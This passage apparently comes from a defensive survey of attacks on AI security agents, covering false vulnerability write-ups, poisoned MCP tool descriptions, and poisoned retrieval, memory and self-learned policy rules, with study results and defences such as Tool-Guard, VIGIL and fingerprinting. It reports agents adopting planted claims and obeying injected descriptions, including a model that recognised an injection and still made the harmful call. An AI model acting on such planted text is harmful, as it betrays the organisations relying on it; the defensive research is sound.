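- **Level 2, knowledge-verifiable.** The flaw is in the code that reads a photo's caption data, and the write-up states that JPEG files cannot hold captions. Nothing in the shop's files settles this, but a model that knows the format knows that they can.
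- **Level 3, runtime-dependent.** The write-up states that last week's release of the library discards damaged photos before they reach the faulty code. The shop's files show only that this release is installed, and the model's training ended before it came out.

In the study, agents almost never adopted level 1 claims and almost always adopted level 3 claims. Results at level 2 depended on the model.

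That finding is partly circular because, for the real vulnerabilities, Park and colleagues based the levels in part on which claims the agent had adopted. The Redis claim is at level 2 because Opus 4.6 rejected it, which a tester could not have been sure of beforehand. The classification is more useful when a reviewer applies it in advance, by asking what the agent could check to find out if a claim were false.

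The answer can change when the agent gets new tools. In the photo example, the claim about last week's release would drop to level 1 if the agent could read the library's source code, or send a damaged photo to a test copy of the shop. None of the agents in the study tried to check an exact version or run a test like this. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026) describes an agent that writes its own tests and runs them in an isolated container. It may mark a vulnerability as confirmed only if it has observed evidence from the running code.

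### What better models can and cannot fix

A better model has a larger *K*, so it can judge more claims from memory. Some claims move from level 3 to level 2, as the Redis claim did. The model also judges claims already at level 2 more reliably, so it accepts fewer false ones.

However, training does not change *S*. A model cannot deduce what last week's release does with damaged photos if nothing it has read describes that release. New software and vulnerabilities keep appearing after training ends, so there will always be new claims at level 3. A better model might be more inclined to look for evidence, but it can do so only if the operator has given it something to examine.

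Newer models still adopt false claims. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested six models in October 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol. The agents wrote entries for the records of invented patients. In some versions of a case, an outside document contained a misleading statement that was not an instruction, such as the wrong side of the body for a finding.

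Without additional safeguards, the agents made a serious error in 25.0% of the cases with a misleading statement and 14.9% of those without one, though the margins of error are wide. When the agents erred in misleading cases, they had usually seen the false information and misjudged it. They opened the misleading document just as often when they got the case right as when they got it wrong, and 58% of the seriously wrong statements they wrote in misleading cases cited that document.

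These rates are far below the 100% in the table of real vulnerabilities, but the tests are not comparable. A radiology agent could often check the outside document against the department's own report, while *Poisoned Playbooks* tested what happens when the agent has little to check against.

### Asking the agent to mark what it cannot check

Park and colleagues tested two defences. The first, verification prompting, tells the agent to separate the claims it can check against the available material from those that depend on runtime behaviour or that it cannot verify. In five exercises where the agent had adopted the false claim every time, adoption fell to 0% in four and to about 0% in the fifth. The agent labelled the false claims as unverified and went back to a strategy based on the source code.

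The defence worked because the agent could check the claims against source code. It had already rejected one of the five false claims, about SQLite, without any special prompt once it found the contradicting code. When no such evidence exists, the prompt can make the agent more cautious but cannot give it the right answer.

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) got much weaker results from a similar prompt. They studied agents that search the web over many steps and then write a long report. The agents never reached the false conclusions when no false documents were present. Adding a single false document put the false conclusion in 54.7% of reports, averaged over six combinations of model and software.

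They then instructed one of these systems to treat retrieved information as unverified until it found corroboration. Depending on the model, adoption fell from 60–76% to 37–57%. The research tasks had no source code to check disputed points against, which may explain much of the difference from the hacking exercises.

Adoption also depended on timing, rising from 40.5% when the false document was there from the start to 85.5% when it appeared just before the agent wrote its report. A security agent that fetches another write-up just before drafting a response plan may be similarly exposed, since it has no steps left to discover a conflict.

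Zhu and colleagues kept only false documents that five models with web access all identified as false when asked to check them. Agents built on three of those models later adopted the documents' conclusions. A model may therefore recognise a false claim when checking it is the whole task, but miss it in the middle of other work. This is a reason for the security agent to check the claim its verdict depends on as a separate step.

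### Retrieving more than one source

The second defence in *Poisoned Playbooks* is multi-source retrieval, in which the agent fetches several documents on the same point and compares them. Park and colleagues report, without giving figures, that this substantially reduced adoption when the collection also held correct documents. It fails under an information monopoly, because a wider search then returns only more of the same weak material.

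An agent can adopt a false claim even when it retrieves many other documents. The agents that Zhu and colleagues tested retrieved ten results per search, most of them from the ordinary web, and still adopted more than half of the false conclusions. To reject a false claim, an agent needs a source that contradicts it, and the relevant pages it retrieves may not include one.

False claims about a vulnerability are hardest to catch in the first days after its disclosure. React2Shell, a critical flaw in the React web framework, is one of the seven vulnerabilities about which Opus 4.6 adopted false claims. React disclosed it on 3 December 2025. Within a day, Lachlan Davidson, who had discovered the flaw, was warning about supposed demonstrations that worked only if a developer had deliberately exposed dangerous functions, which the real flaw did not require.

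Davidson (2025) wrote in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* that publications and even some vulnerability databases had referred to these demonstrations, and worried that people would wrongly conclude their services were safe. Nothing suggests that anyone wrote the demonstrations to mislead AI agents. But an agent comparing sources that day could have found several that agreed and were all wrong.

Better evidence soon became available. According to Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025), a working attack was public by the afternoon of 4 December. The next morning, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. An agent that had dismissed the flaw on 3 December would have needed to reassess it two days later.

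An organisation could avoid much of this by limiting its agent to established sources. Park and colleagues consider that reasonable for a vulnerability like Log4Shell, which experts have studied for years. For a new vulnerability, established sources may not have published anything yet, and the agent is most useful when it can read whatever exists. Park and colleagues recommend treating a strategy that rests on one unverifiable claim as provisional, and having the system look for more evidence or ask a person before acting on it.

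### How "not exploitable" becomes an omission

The agents in *Poisoned Playbooks* analysed vulnerabilities but had no policy to enforce, approvals to obtain or response plan to write. The study therefore does not measure how often a false claim would defeat a security agent's rules, though the retailer's case shows how one could.

Suppose the agent receives an alert that someone has sent the shop a request designed to exploit the flaw in the photo library. The agent retrieves the write-up about last week's release, concludes that the attack could not have worked, and closes the alert as a failed attempt without writing a plan for the verifier to check.

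If the attack worked, a separate check of the event records against the retailer's first rule may still catch it. But if the intruder's commands left no clear record, only the agent's finding could have prompted a response.

A more ambitious rule could make matters worse. Suppose the retailer also required its agent to isolate any public server with an exploitable flaw until staff had patched it. The verifier would need input on whether the flaw is exploitable. If that input came from the agent, the false write-up would keep the rule from applying, and the agent could write a plan without isolation that complied with every rule. Eminovic and colleagues found the same limitation in their radiology rules, which could check where a statement came from but not whether it was right. Even with those rules and a second model as a checker, 17.4% of the cases with a misleading statement ended in a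 serious error.

Many organisations already pass such findings from one system to another. CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022) defines a common format in which a product's status is "affected", "not affected", "fixed" or "under investigation". It also defines five reasons for "not affected", for example that the product never runs the vulnerable code. Software can read these fields and act on them automatically. CISA stresses that each is its author's assertion, which the recipient need not accept.

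Agents misjudge exploitability even when nobody is trying to deceive them. *VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 75 cases from 35 real software projects. Each case paired a project with a known vulnerability in a component it used. Experts had determined that the vulnerability affected the project in 22 cases. On average over three runs, GPT-5.5 recognised about 16 of these and Claude Opus 4.6 about 19.

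In the other 53 cases the project was not affected, so "not affected" is usually the correct answer. Watching for unusual verdicts therefore won't catch a false "not affected." The agent's stated reason is also an unreliable check. GPT-5.5 got the status right in 89.3% of cases but got both the status and the reason right in only 78.2%, although some of the reasons marked wrong were arguably valid.

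Some systems test only the findings that call for action. The pipeline in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) runs a live test in an isolated container when its first analysis indicates that a flaw is exploitable. This catches false alarms, but the pipeline never tests flaws that the analysis wrongly dismisses. A security agent's dismissals need evidence at least as much as its confirmations do.

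The retailer could require every "not exploitable" finding to cite the file, version record or test result that supports it. A finding that rests only on a write-up would then stay "under investigation" and keep the alert open. Verification prompting would help here, because it makes the agent label the claims it could not check. But the label is useless if the system still accepts an unverified claim as a reason not to act.

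This rule adds work for staff. In *VEX-Bench*, about seven in ten warnings concerned projects that were not affected, and staff would have to review all of those too if the agent could verify none of its dismissals. The agent can reduce that number by gathering evidence itself, for example by running a test on a copy of the server.

### Owners and reviewers for runbooks and tickets

Internal documents are harder for an outsider to change than public ones, and agents are likely to trust them more. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that run networks and IT systems, classes internal runbooks as semi-trusted because they are valuable but may be outdated or tampered with. It treats tickets as untrusted, like text from outside the organisation.

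Tickets deserve less trust because so many people can write in them. At the retailer, a ticket may contain a customer's complaint, a supplier's email, a colleague's guess about the cause and the duty manager's approval for a restore. The verifier should take the approval from its own field in the ticket system and ignore claims of approval anywhere else. Bilal and colleagues would let an agent use tickets and runbooks as leads, but it must confirm them against independent evidence before proposing a change. No such document should directly authorise a privileged action.

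For runbooks, they recommend reviewing or digitally signing each document, and filtering searches by owner and age. At the retailer, the agent could be limited to runbooks that a named owner has reviewed in the past six months. The system should alert the owner when a runbook passes the six-month limit, because losing it from the search results could leave the agent without the right procedure during an incident.

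An outdated runbook can mislead an agent even without an attacker. If the runbook for restoring a server names a backup system that the retailer replaced last year, the agent gets a false technical fact from a trusted source. Bilal and colleagues want tests of operations agents to include incorrect tickets and outdated runbooks, because tests with only clean documents make agents look safer than they are.

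Reviewing every change to a runbook can be quite manageable. *Operational Runbooks as Living Documents* (D'Antonio, Xie and Guo, 2026) followed a collection of runbooks and related documents at Amazon Web Services for 17 weeks. The collection grew from 57 to 78 documents through 28 reviewed changes, fewer than two a week. After each incident, a tool compared the guidance engineers had received with what they had done and flagged possible gaps. People wrote all the changes, and each went through the usual review and approval. The study tracked how the wording changed but did not check whether the documents were correct, so it doesn't show how many errors reviewers missed.

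*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (Xie, 2025) describes an agent that suggests edits to a runbook after analysing an incident. This saves work, but it can bring untrusted text into a trusted document. If an intruder's false explanation ended up in a ticket, the agent could copy it into a suggested edit, and once a reviewer approved the edit, responses to every later incident would draw on it. Reviewers therefore need to see which log entry, ticket or web page each new claim came from. The same applies to changes to the policy text and the agent's memory.

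Review will miss some false documents, so the organisation needs a way to undo the damage. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends preparing procedures to quarantine poisoned documents and identify the sessions they affected. Removing the document stops new mistakes but leaves the old verdicts in place. If the retailer's agent records which documents it used for each verdict, staff can find and reopen every alert it closed because of the false write-up.

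## Misleading tool descriptions

Tool descriptions are in an agent's context at every step, whereas a poisoned playbook reaches the agent only when a search returns it. A false description can therefore influence the agent on any alert for as long as the tool stays connected.

### How an agent learns about its tools

Many agents get their tool descriptions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside tools. According to *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), a survey of the protocol's security, agents can discover and choose tools on their own as they work, so developers no longer have to map tools to purposes in advance.

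A supplier offers tools through an MCP server, a program that runs on the organisation's machines or the supplier's. At the start of a session, the agent's software requests a list of tools from each connected server. The server returns each tool's name, a prose description and a schema listing the details a call must contain. The software copies all this text into the model's context. MCP sets no limit on a description's length or content, as Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) point out in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*.

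The model therefore has every description in its context before it calls any tool. Suppose the retailer connects its agent to an outside supplier's lookup tool, which reports whether an internet address has a history of attacks. The model sees that tool's description alongside those of the retailer's own tools for isolating hosts and blocking addresses. If the lookup tool's description contains false guidance about when to block an address, the agent may follow it and call the retailer's blocking tool. The record would then show a normal call to a trusted tool, and possibly no call to the lookup tool. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this cross-tool description poisoning.

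Researchers have described several effects of false descriptions, of which three matter most here:

- A description adds a false prerequisite, so the agent takes a harmful extra step before the one it needs.
- A description makes a tool look better suited to the task than it is, so the agent picks it over a safer tool with the same purpose.
- A supplier changes a description after the organisation has approved the tool, so the agent works from text that nobody has reviewed. Security researchers call this a rug pull.

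At the retailer, a false prerequisite in a tool description might lead the agent to add a restore before evidence collection. The verifier would catch this because one of its three rules covers that order. A description that biases the agent's choice of tool might lead it to send the shop's logs to an outside analysis service instead of the retailer's own, and none of the rules covers that.

### How common poisoned descriptions are

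Studies differ widely on how common tool poisoning is. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, scanned 1,899 open-source MCP servers and reported tool poisoning in 5.5% of them, or about 100. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned 14,353 servers from the official public registry and found none. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found 18 servers with suspicious tool text across four other registries.

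Much of the gap probably comes from the scanners. Kraishan's scanner looked for blatant instructions and would have missed disguised ones. It also recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories it examined, so its result of zero applies only to that subset.

Other scanners may flag too many descriptions, because harmless ones often mention other tools. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* attributes five of its cases to developers who mentioned other tools without realising that this could confuse a model. When Shaikh and Montaruli ran a simple scanner on 125 harmless descriptions, it flagged nine, six of them only because they pointed to a related tool. Some of the servers in Hasan and colleagues' 5.5% figure may be harmless in the same way, although that study used a different scanner.

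Inaccurate tool descriptions are far more common than clearly malicious ones. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) compared descriptions with the code behind them and found at least one mismatch in 775 of 2,214 servers (35%). In about a quarter of the mismatches, the tool had a side effect that its description omitted. A SOC that connects to a public server is therefore much more likely to get a badly described tool than a poisoned one, unless an attacker is targeting the SOC.

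### How often agents follow them

*MCPTox* (2025), an early benchmark for this attack, used tools from 45 real MCP servers and found an average attack success rate of 36.5%. It also moved attack texts from an older prompt-injection benchmark into tool descriptions and concluded that they were too weak to test this channel. An agent that passes ordinary prompt-injection tests may therefore still be vulnerable to a poisoned description.

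*MCPTox* counted an attack as successful if the model requested the harmful call. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli went further by running the tools and recording whether anything reached a server that stood in for the attacker's. They combined 45 attack scenarios with 18 models and 12 set-ups: 11 frameworks (ready-made software for building agents) and one direct connection to a model. Most attacks tried to make the agent send out a secret file. Excluding errors and combinations that could not run, 22.9% of the attempts succeeded. These are the rates for 10 of the models:

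| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The secret reached the attacker's server in 12% of the successful attempts. In another 65%, the agent made the call the attacker wanted but nothing reached the server, often because the tool it called was a dummy that only recorded the request.

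According to *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), *MCPTox* found that more capable models were often easier to exploit. The newer results are mixed. The latest Claude models did much better than their predecessors, but Mistral Large 3 did twice as badly as Mistral Large 2, so an operator can't infer a model's resistance from its size or release date and has to test the model itself.

As with planted log text, recognising the attack did not always stop the model from carrying it out. In 4 of the 10 successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model described the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call.

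The choice of framework mattered less. Nine of the 12 set-ups had overall rates between 23% and 26%, and none of the frameworks checked descriptions for hidden instructions. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6%, because it does not allow two tools to be registered with the same name, and 14 of the 45 scenarios reused the name of a legitimate tool. AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, but only because its software rarely completed the outgoing calls the model requested. Shaikh and Montaruli warn against treating AG2 as hardened.

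The low rates for the best models may not hold for new attacks, because Shaikh and Montaruli based their scenarios on published techniques and the models may have seen similar examples in training. They also measured only stolen data and unwanted actions, so they would have counted an agent as resistant even if a false description had led it not to isolate a server.

### Planning in isolation

Shi and colleagues built a defence called Tool-Guard. When an agent proposes a suspicious call, the tool it wants to use may be perfectly sound, and the misleading text may be in another tool's description. Tool-Guard therefore separates the two instead of removing the tool:

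1. The system keeps two lists of tools. All tools start on the main list, and the "influenced" list is empty.
2. At each step, the system asks the model for the next action twice, each time showing it only the descriptions from one list. The model can also answer that no tool on that list is suitable.
3. If one of the answers is a tool call, the system takes it. If both are, the system picks one by a fixed rule or at random. If neither is, the task ends.
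4. Before the call runs, a language model checks whether it is a plausible next step, given the user's request and the calls made so far. It also checks whether the details of the call, such as an account number, come from the request or an earlier tool result. Neither check uses the tool descriptions.
5. If either check fails, the system moves the proposed tool to the influenced list and plans the step again. It allows three attempts at the same call.

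Suppose the lookup tool's description leads the retailer's agent to propose blocking the retailer's card payment processor. The processor's address appears in neither the alert nor any tool result, so the second check fails and the blocking tool moves to the influenced list. The agent can still use that tool, but the model now considers it without seeing the lookup tool's description.

Shi and colleagues tested Tool-Guard on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work. They poisoned about 40% of the tools, choosing ones that agents rarely used. Averaged over five runs, the results with Tool-Guard were:

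| Model | Attack success rate | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.8% | 65.7% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 69.1% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.4% | 61.8% | 38.2% |

Without a defence, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o mini, one of the more resistant models, in about 10% of tasks. Shi and colleagues report that most models completed about as many tasks with Tool-Guard as without it. The main drawback was that Tool-Guard slowed the agent down. In tests with GPT-4o mini, tasks took about 3.7 times as long, with the average banking task going from 4 seconds to 15. The agent also used about 1.45 times as many tokens.

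The checks provided most of the protection against attacks. When Shi and colleagues removed the separate planning and kept only the checks, GPT-4o's attack success rate stayed at 2.1%, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 59% to 27%. The separate planning therefore mainly helps the agent finish its work after a check has rejected a call.

Tool-Guard was also tested, using GPT-4o mini, against attackers who knew how it worked. Descriptions written to get past one or both checks never succeeded. Without a defence, two automated methods for refining the text raised the attack success rate to 15% and 13%. With Tool-Guard, one method succeeded in 2 of the 97 tasks and the other in none. The checks are hard for attackers to influence because they do not read the poisoned description. But the sample is small, and all the models in these experiments are old.

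Tool-Guard's second check is less useful for a security agent than for an office assistant. It accepts a detail that appeared in an earlier tool result, and a security agent's tool results include logs that attackers can write to. If an intruder planted the payment company's address in a log, the check could accept it. Shi and colleagues changed only the descriptions and left the tools working normally, so their results do not cover this case.

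### Verifying before committing

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, also distrust what tools return. Their system uses language models to explore possible courses of action and check them before any call takes effect:

1. One model reads only the user's request. It writes an outline of the task and a set of limits, for example that a travel booking may pay a business but not a private individual.
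2. Another step rewrites tool descriptions and results as neutral statements, removing commands and false urgency.
3. The agent uses the rewritten text to draft several possible sequences of calls without running them.
4. A verifier rejects any sequence that breaks the limits, then asks whether each remaining one is needed to fulfil the request.
5. The agent carries out an approved sequence. If the verifier rejects a sequence, the agent goes back and tries another.

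Lin and colleagues tested VIGIL on SIREN, their own benchmark, which has 959 attacks through tool descriptions, tool results and error messages. Its library of 496 tools includes many with overlapping purposes, so the agent often has to choose between similar ones. The attack success rates were:

| Attack | Qwen3-max, no defence | Qwen3-max, VIGIL | Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, VIGIL |
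|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction in a description | 88.5% | 16.1% | 64.9% | 23.0% |
| False prerequisite | 71.2% | 1.1% | 69.6% | 1.6% |
| Biased choice between tools | 65.4% | 24.0% | 54.2% | 38.0% |
| All 959 attacks | 73.8% | 8.1% | 58.9% | 12.0% |

VIGIL stopped nearly all the false prerequisites but far fewer of the biased choices, probably because an unnecessary step stands out when the verifier compares it with the request, while a malicious tool that seems to do what the user asked for does not. Before an incident, the retailer would need to decide which log-analysis service its agent may use, because checking the agent's intent can't settle that.

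Without an attack, VIGIL reduced the share of tasks completed much more for Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 65.3% to 40.8%) than for Qwen3-max (from 79.6% to 74.5%). Under attack, it raised the share completed safely from 12.9% to 18.5% for Gemini and from 16.0% to 27.5% for Qwen3-max.

The same tests included CaMeL, a defence that fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads outside data. With Qwen3-max, 45% of the attacks that placed direct instructions in tool descriptions still succeeded against CaMeL. The plan depends on the tool descriptions, so fixing it early does not help if a description is poisoned.

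VIGIL's main evaluation includes no attackers who knew how the defence worked. This gap is important because the rewriting step and the verifier are both language models. The rewriting model has to read the hostile text to clean it. When Lin and colleagues removed the rewriting step, the attack success rate on Qwen3-max rose from 8% to 24%.

VIGIL also assumes that a trustworthy request defines the task. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that its fixed limits may not suit work in which the agent's findings lead to new goals, as they often do in incident response. The retailer's agent starts from an alert, which may contain text written by an intruder. So the limits would have to come from the retailer's standing instructions and allow the agent to isolate a server that the first alert did not mention.

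Neither VIGIL nor Tool-Guard is designed to detect omissions, because both check only the calls an agent proposes. If a false description convinces the agent that a server is already isolated, the retailer still depends on its first rule to catch the missing step.

### Fixed lists and fingerprints

Some simpler checks need no language model. One is a fixed list of approved tools, which stops a server from adding a tool to the agent's context just by offering it. *InfrastructureSentinel* (Kumar, Tripathy and colleagues) uses such a list as an example policy for agents that manage data centres, and has a second language model check each plan against it. Ordinary code can make the same comparison. It should also reject duplicate tool names, since Pydantic AI blocked many of the scenarios that way.

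The second check detects changes by storing a hash of each tool's description and schema when staff approve it. Each time the server sends its tool list, the system compares the hashes and sends any tool that has changed back for review. Shaikh and Montaruli recommend this, but none of the frameworks they tested does it. These frameworks request the list at most once per session, so the hashes need to be stored outside the session for the comparison to work.

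Shaikh and Montaruli reported problems to the developers of four products, and all four declined to treat them as security flaws. The MCP developers replied that the application using a tool should review its calls. LangChain's developers said their library should pass descriptions on unchanged. Microsoft, which develops the AutoGen framework, pointed to documentation that classes MCP servers as trusted. An organisation that wants fingerprints will therefore probably have to add them itself.

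The public registry can't replace them, because it does not record tool definitions. It does record each server's general description, software packages and network address. Kraishan found that 51% of the 8,900 servers with more than one version had changed at least one of these. About 4% had moved to a different host under the same name, and installed clients received no notice. Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. Kraishan recommends that clients also record the server's host and a fingerprint of its software package, and alert the user if either changes.

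Frequent changes create more review work. The retailer can keep the approved version of a tool that runs on its own machines and review changes only when it upgrades. It can't do this with a tool that runs on the supplier's server. If a changed fingerprint disables the tool for isolating hosts, staff need another way to isolate them until the review is finished.

A fingerprint shows only that the text is the same as before, so the first review has to be careful. Automated scanning can help a little. Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios, and some of those it missed placed the attack outside the description. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) adds two measures, recording where each tool came from and showing users what it can do before they enable it.

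### When the verifier relies on the same description

The retailer's rules refer to four actions, but its agent calls tools by name, so the verifier needs to know which action each tool performs. If it gets this from the tool descriptions, a false description can lead to a rule violation even when the agent and the verifier both work correctly.

Suppose the retailer adds a supplier's tool that collects evidence and then restores the server from a backup, but its description mentions only the evidence collection. The verifier classes the call as evidence collection, which needs no approval, and passes the plan. The tool then restores the server without the duty manager's approval. A model-based verifier given the same description would be missing the same information as a deterministic one.

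The same weakness can cause an omission. Suppose an update makes the isolation tool send a request to the network team instead of disconnecting the host, but the tool's description stays the same. The plan still appears to include isolation, so it satisfies the first rule, but the intruder stays connected. Checking the description's fingerprint would not reveal the change either.

The retailer can avoid this by keeping its own record of what each tool does. Staff would run each tool on a spare machine, note all its effects, and store them with the tool's version and fingerprint. The verifier would use that record and refuse any tool without an entry. Staff would have to regularly retest any tool that runs on a supplier's server, because its code can change without notice. After an isolation, ordinary code can check the network records to confirm that the host has stopped communicating. An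 approval check in the backup system itself would also stop the hidden restore.

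## Corrupted retrieval, memory and learned rules

A false write-up misleads a security agent about one vulnerability. Other entries have more authority, such as a clause of the organisation's policy, a record of how the agent handled an earlier case, or a rule that a defence generated for its own use after an attack. If one of these is false, the agent may apply it to every later case that is similar.

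### From planted answers to planted precedents

Research on corrupted retrieval began with question answering. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, added five false texts per target question to a collection of about 2.7 million. In one set of tests, the models of the time then gave the attacker's answer to 97% of those questions. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that the attack works only when the false texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved.

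*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to agents' memories and knowledge bases. The researchers planted false examples of past tasks, which made up less than 0.1% of the entries and were meant to be retrieved only when a request contained a trigger phrase. The agents retrieved the examples in 82% of attempts and carried out the attacker's aim in 63%. The examples had almost no effect on ordinary requests.

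Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker could write to the store. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises earlier memory attacks for assuming direct access to the store or the agent. Later studies look instead at outside text that the agent itself saves while working. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways this can happen:

- The agent obeys an instruction in the text to remember something.
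- The agent has standing orders to save useful information, and the text looks useful.
- The agent summarises a long session to free up space, and the summary keeps the text. (It can also lose a genuine approval this way.)
- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure, including any step that the text added.

One of the tested attacks plants a false precedent, an invented record of a past task that supposedly went well. In tests on two agents running the open model GPT-OSS-120B, OpenClaw saved the false precedent in 32% of attempts and HERMES in 73%. Once saved, it changed the agent's behaviour in a later session in 12% of cases on OpenClaw and 35% on HERMES. Multiplying these rates gives a start-to-finish success rate of about 4% on OpenClaw and 26% on HERMES.

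Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to how the agents handle memory. HERMES saves more freely and loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when it chooses to.

At the retailer, the verifier checks the ticket system, so it would block an unapproved restore even if the agent relied on a false record that the duty manager had waived approval. But the agent could close an alert without writing a plan because of a false record that analysts had already dismissed the same alert.

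Injection detectors often miss such entries. The best of the four that Dash and colleagues tested caught 84% of the attacks that contained telltale patterns such as explicit commands, but only 42.5% of those that read like ordinary facts, precedents or procedures. Research on defences has concentrated on the attacks that are easier to detect. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that most defensive work addresses injection and comparatively little addresses poisoning.

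### How long a planted entry lasts

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) gave an agent long sequences of office tasks and planted a single instruction in one tool result during the first task of each sequence. They ran the agent on GPT-5.6-Luna with five memory systems. Depending on the system, it carried out the attacker's aim in 8% to 21% of the later tasks. When the researchers tuned the planted text to each system, the range was 9% to 46%.

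Retrieval mattered as much as storage. Graphiti, one of the five systems, kept some form of the planted text in 98% of runs but returned it in only a third of later tasks, because its searches return short facts about how things are related, not full session records.

A long history also weakens the effect. In another test, Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations, and the share of affected tasks ranged from zero to 5.3%. But with the memory system Memora, 45% of the task sequences still contained at least one affected task. A security agent handles many alerts, so even a small chance of error on each one can make at least one error likely.

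Deleting the original entry may not end the problem, because the agent can save new notes based on it. In 18% to 40% of the later tasks where the agent retrieved the untuned text, at least one copy came from an entry written or altered after the first task. Dash and colleagues recommend recording where each memory entry came from so the system can quarantine those from untrusted sources. To help with clean-up, the record should also list which older entries were in the agent's context when it wrote the new one.

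### Policy fetched from a vector store

Some designs use retrieval to supply the policy itself. Roy, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-ZTA*, built an access-control system for a simulated military network, in which language-model agents decide whether a drone, for example, may write to a shared database. It follows the zero-trust principle, under which the system checks every request, even one from inside the network. A request goes through these steps:

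1. An enforcement point intercepts the request and adds details about the device, session and certificate.
2. A coordinating agent consults core agents responsible for identity, certificates and known threats.
3. Each agent searches its own collection of policy rules in a vector store, a database that finds text by similarity of meaning. Up to five of the closest matches go into its prompt.
4. Each agent answers "allow" or "deny", with a trust score and a confidence between 0 and 1. If any core agent answers "deny", the system refuses the request.
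5. Otherwise, supporting agents assess matters such as the condition of the device, and ordinary code combines all the scores.

If agent *i* gives trust score *s<sub>i</sub>* with confidence *c<sub>i</sub>*, the combined score is

$$
T = \frac{\sum_i c_i s_i}{\sum_i c_i}
$$

The system allows the request if *T* reaches the threshold for that part of the network, such as 0.85 for a classified zone. This last step is deterministic, but the scores come from models that have read whichever rules the search returned.

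Roy and colleagues always retrieve the same number of rules and set the model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most likely next word instead of choosing partly by chance. In principle, the same request will then get the same answer every time if the model and the stored rules stay the same, but in practice this is not certain. They first present these settings as a remedy for inconsistent answers, but later acknowledge that they cannot guarantee reproducibility and did not measure it.

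Even perfect repeatability would not guarantee that the stored policy is genuine. If someone adds a false rule that ranks among the five closest matches, an agent with these settings will retrieve it every time and may repeat the same wrong decision. The false rule can also push a genuine one into sixth place, which leaves it out of the prompt. A reviewer who sent the same request 20 times and always got the same answer would see no sign of a problem.

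Roy and colleagues argue that a compromised agent could block access but never grant it alone. That limit holds only if another agent objects to the request. In one of their examples, the identity agent refused a request because another session was already using the same certificate, while the certificate agent allowed it with a trust score of 1. If a false rule had led the identity agent to accept shared certificates, no core agent would have objected, and the outcome would have depended on the supporting agents. Roy and colleagues did not test any attack on the stored rules.

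Retrieval can also miss a rule when no attacker is involved. Roy and colleagues tested retrieval with seven rules and seven queries, each describing the condition in one rule. The right rule ranked first for six queries and second for the other. An organisation with hundreds of rules and less tidy requests could expect more misses, which would leave the agent without rules it needs to apply.

Roy and colleagues compared the agents with the same policy written as fixed rules in code. The fixed rules decided all 160 test requests correctly, and a sample request took 0.7 milliseconds. The agents got 95% right, wrongly allowing three requests and refusing five, and took between 46 and 134 seconds on the requests that were timed. Much of the delay is probably due to running the model without a graphics processor. The test also favoured the fixed rules, because they covered every situation in it.

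### Rules that a defence writes for itself

Other systems add to their own policy as they work. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes one called SED. After each task, a language model reads the full record and decides whether the agent did something harmful. If so, the model writes a general rule that describes when it applies, what to look for and how to respond. Before each new task, SED retrieves the three most relevant rules, plus any broader rules that cover them, and adds them to the agent's prompt. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) describes a similar defence that learns prompt rules and tool-call checks separately.

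SED works against the attacks it is meant to stop. On AgentDojo, it cut the success rate of prompt injection against DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 49% to 0.42%. When there was no attack, the agent completed as many tasks with SED as without it.

Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, examined what SED learns when an injection succeeds. Using AgentDojo's workplace-messaging tasks, they planted an instruction to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeyed, and SED's judge correctly marked the episode as harmful. SED should then have learned to ignore membership changes requested by untrusted content, but it could instead write a rule that treated membership changes themselves as unsafe.

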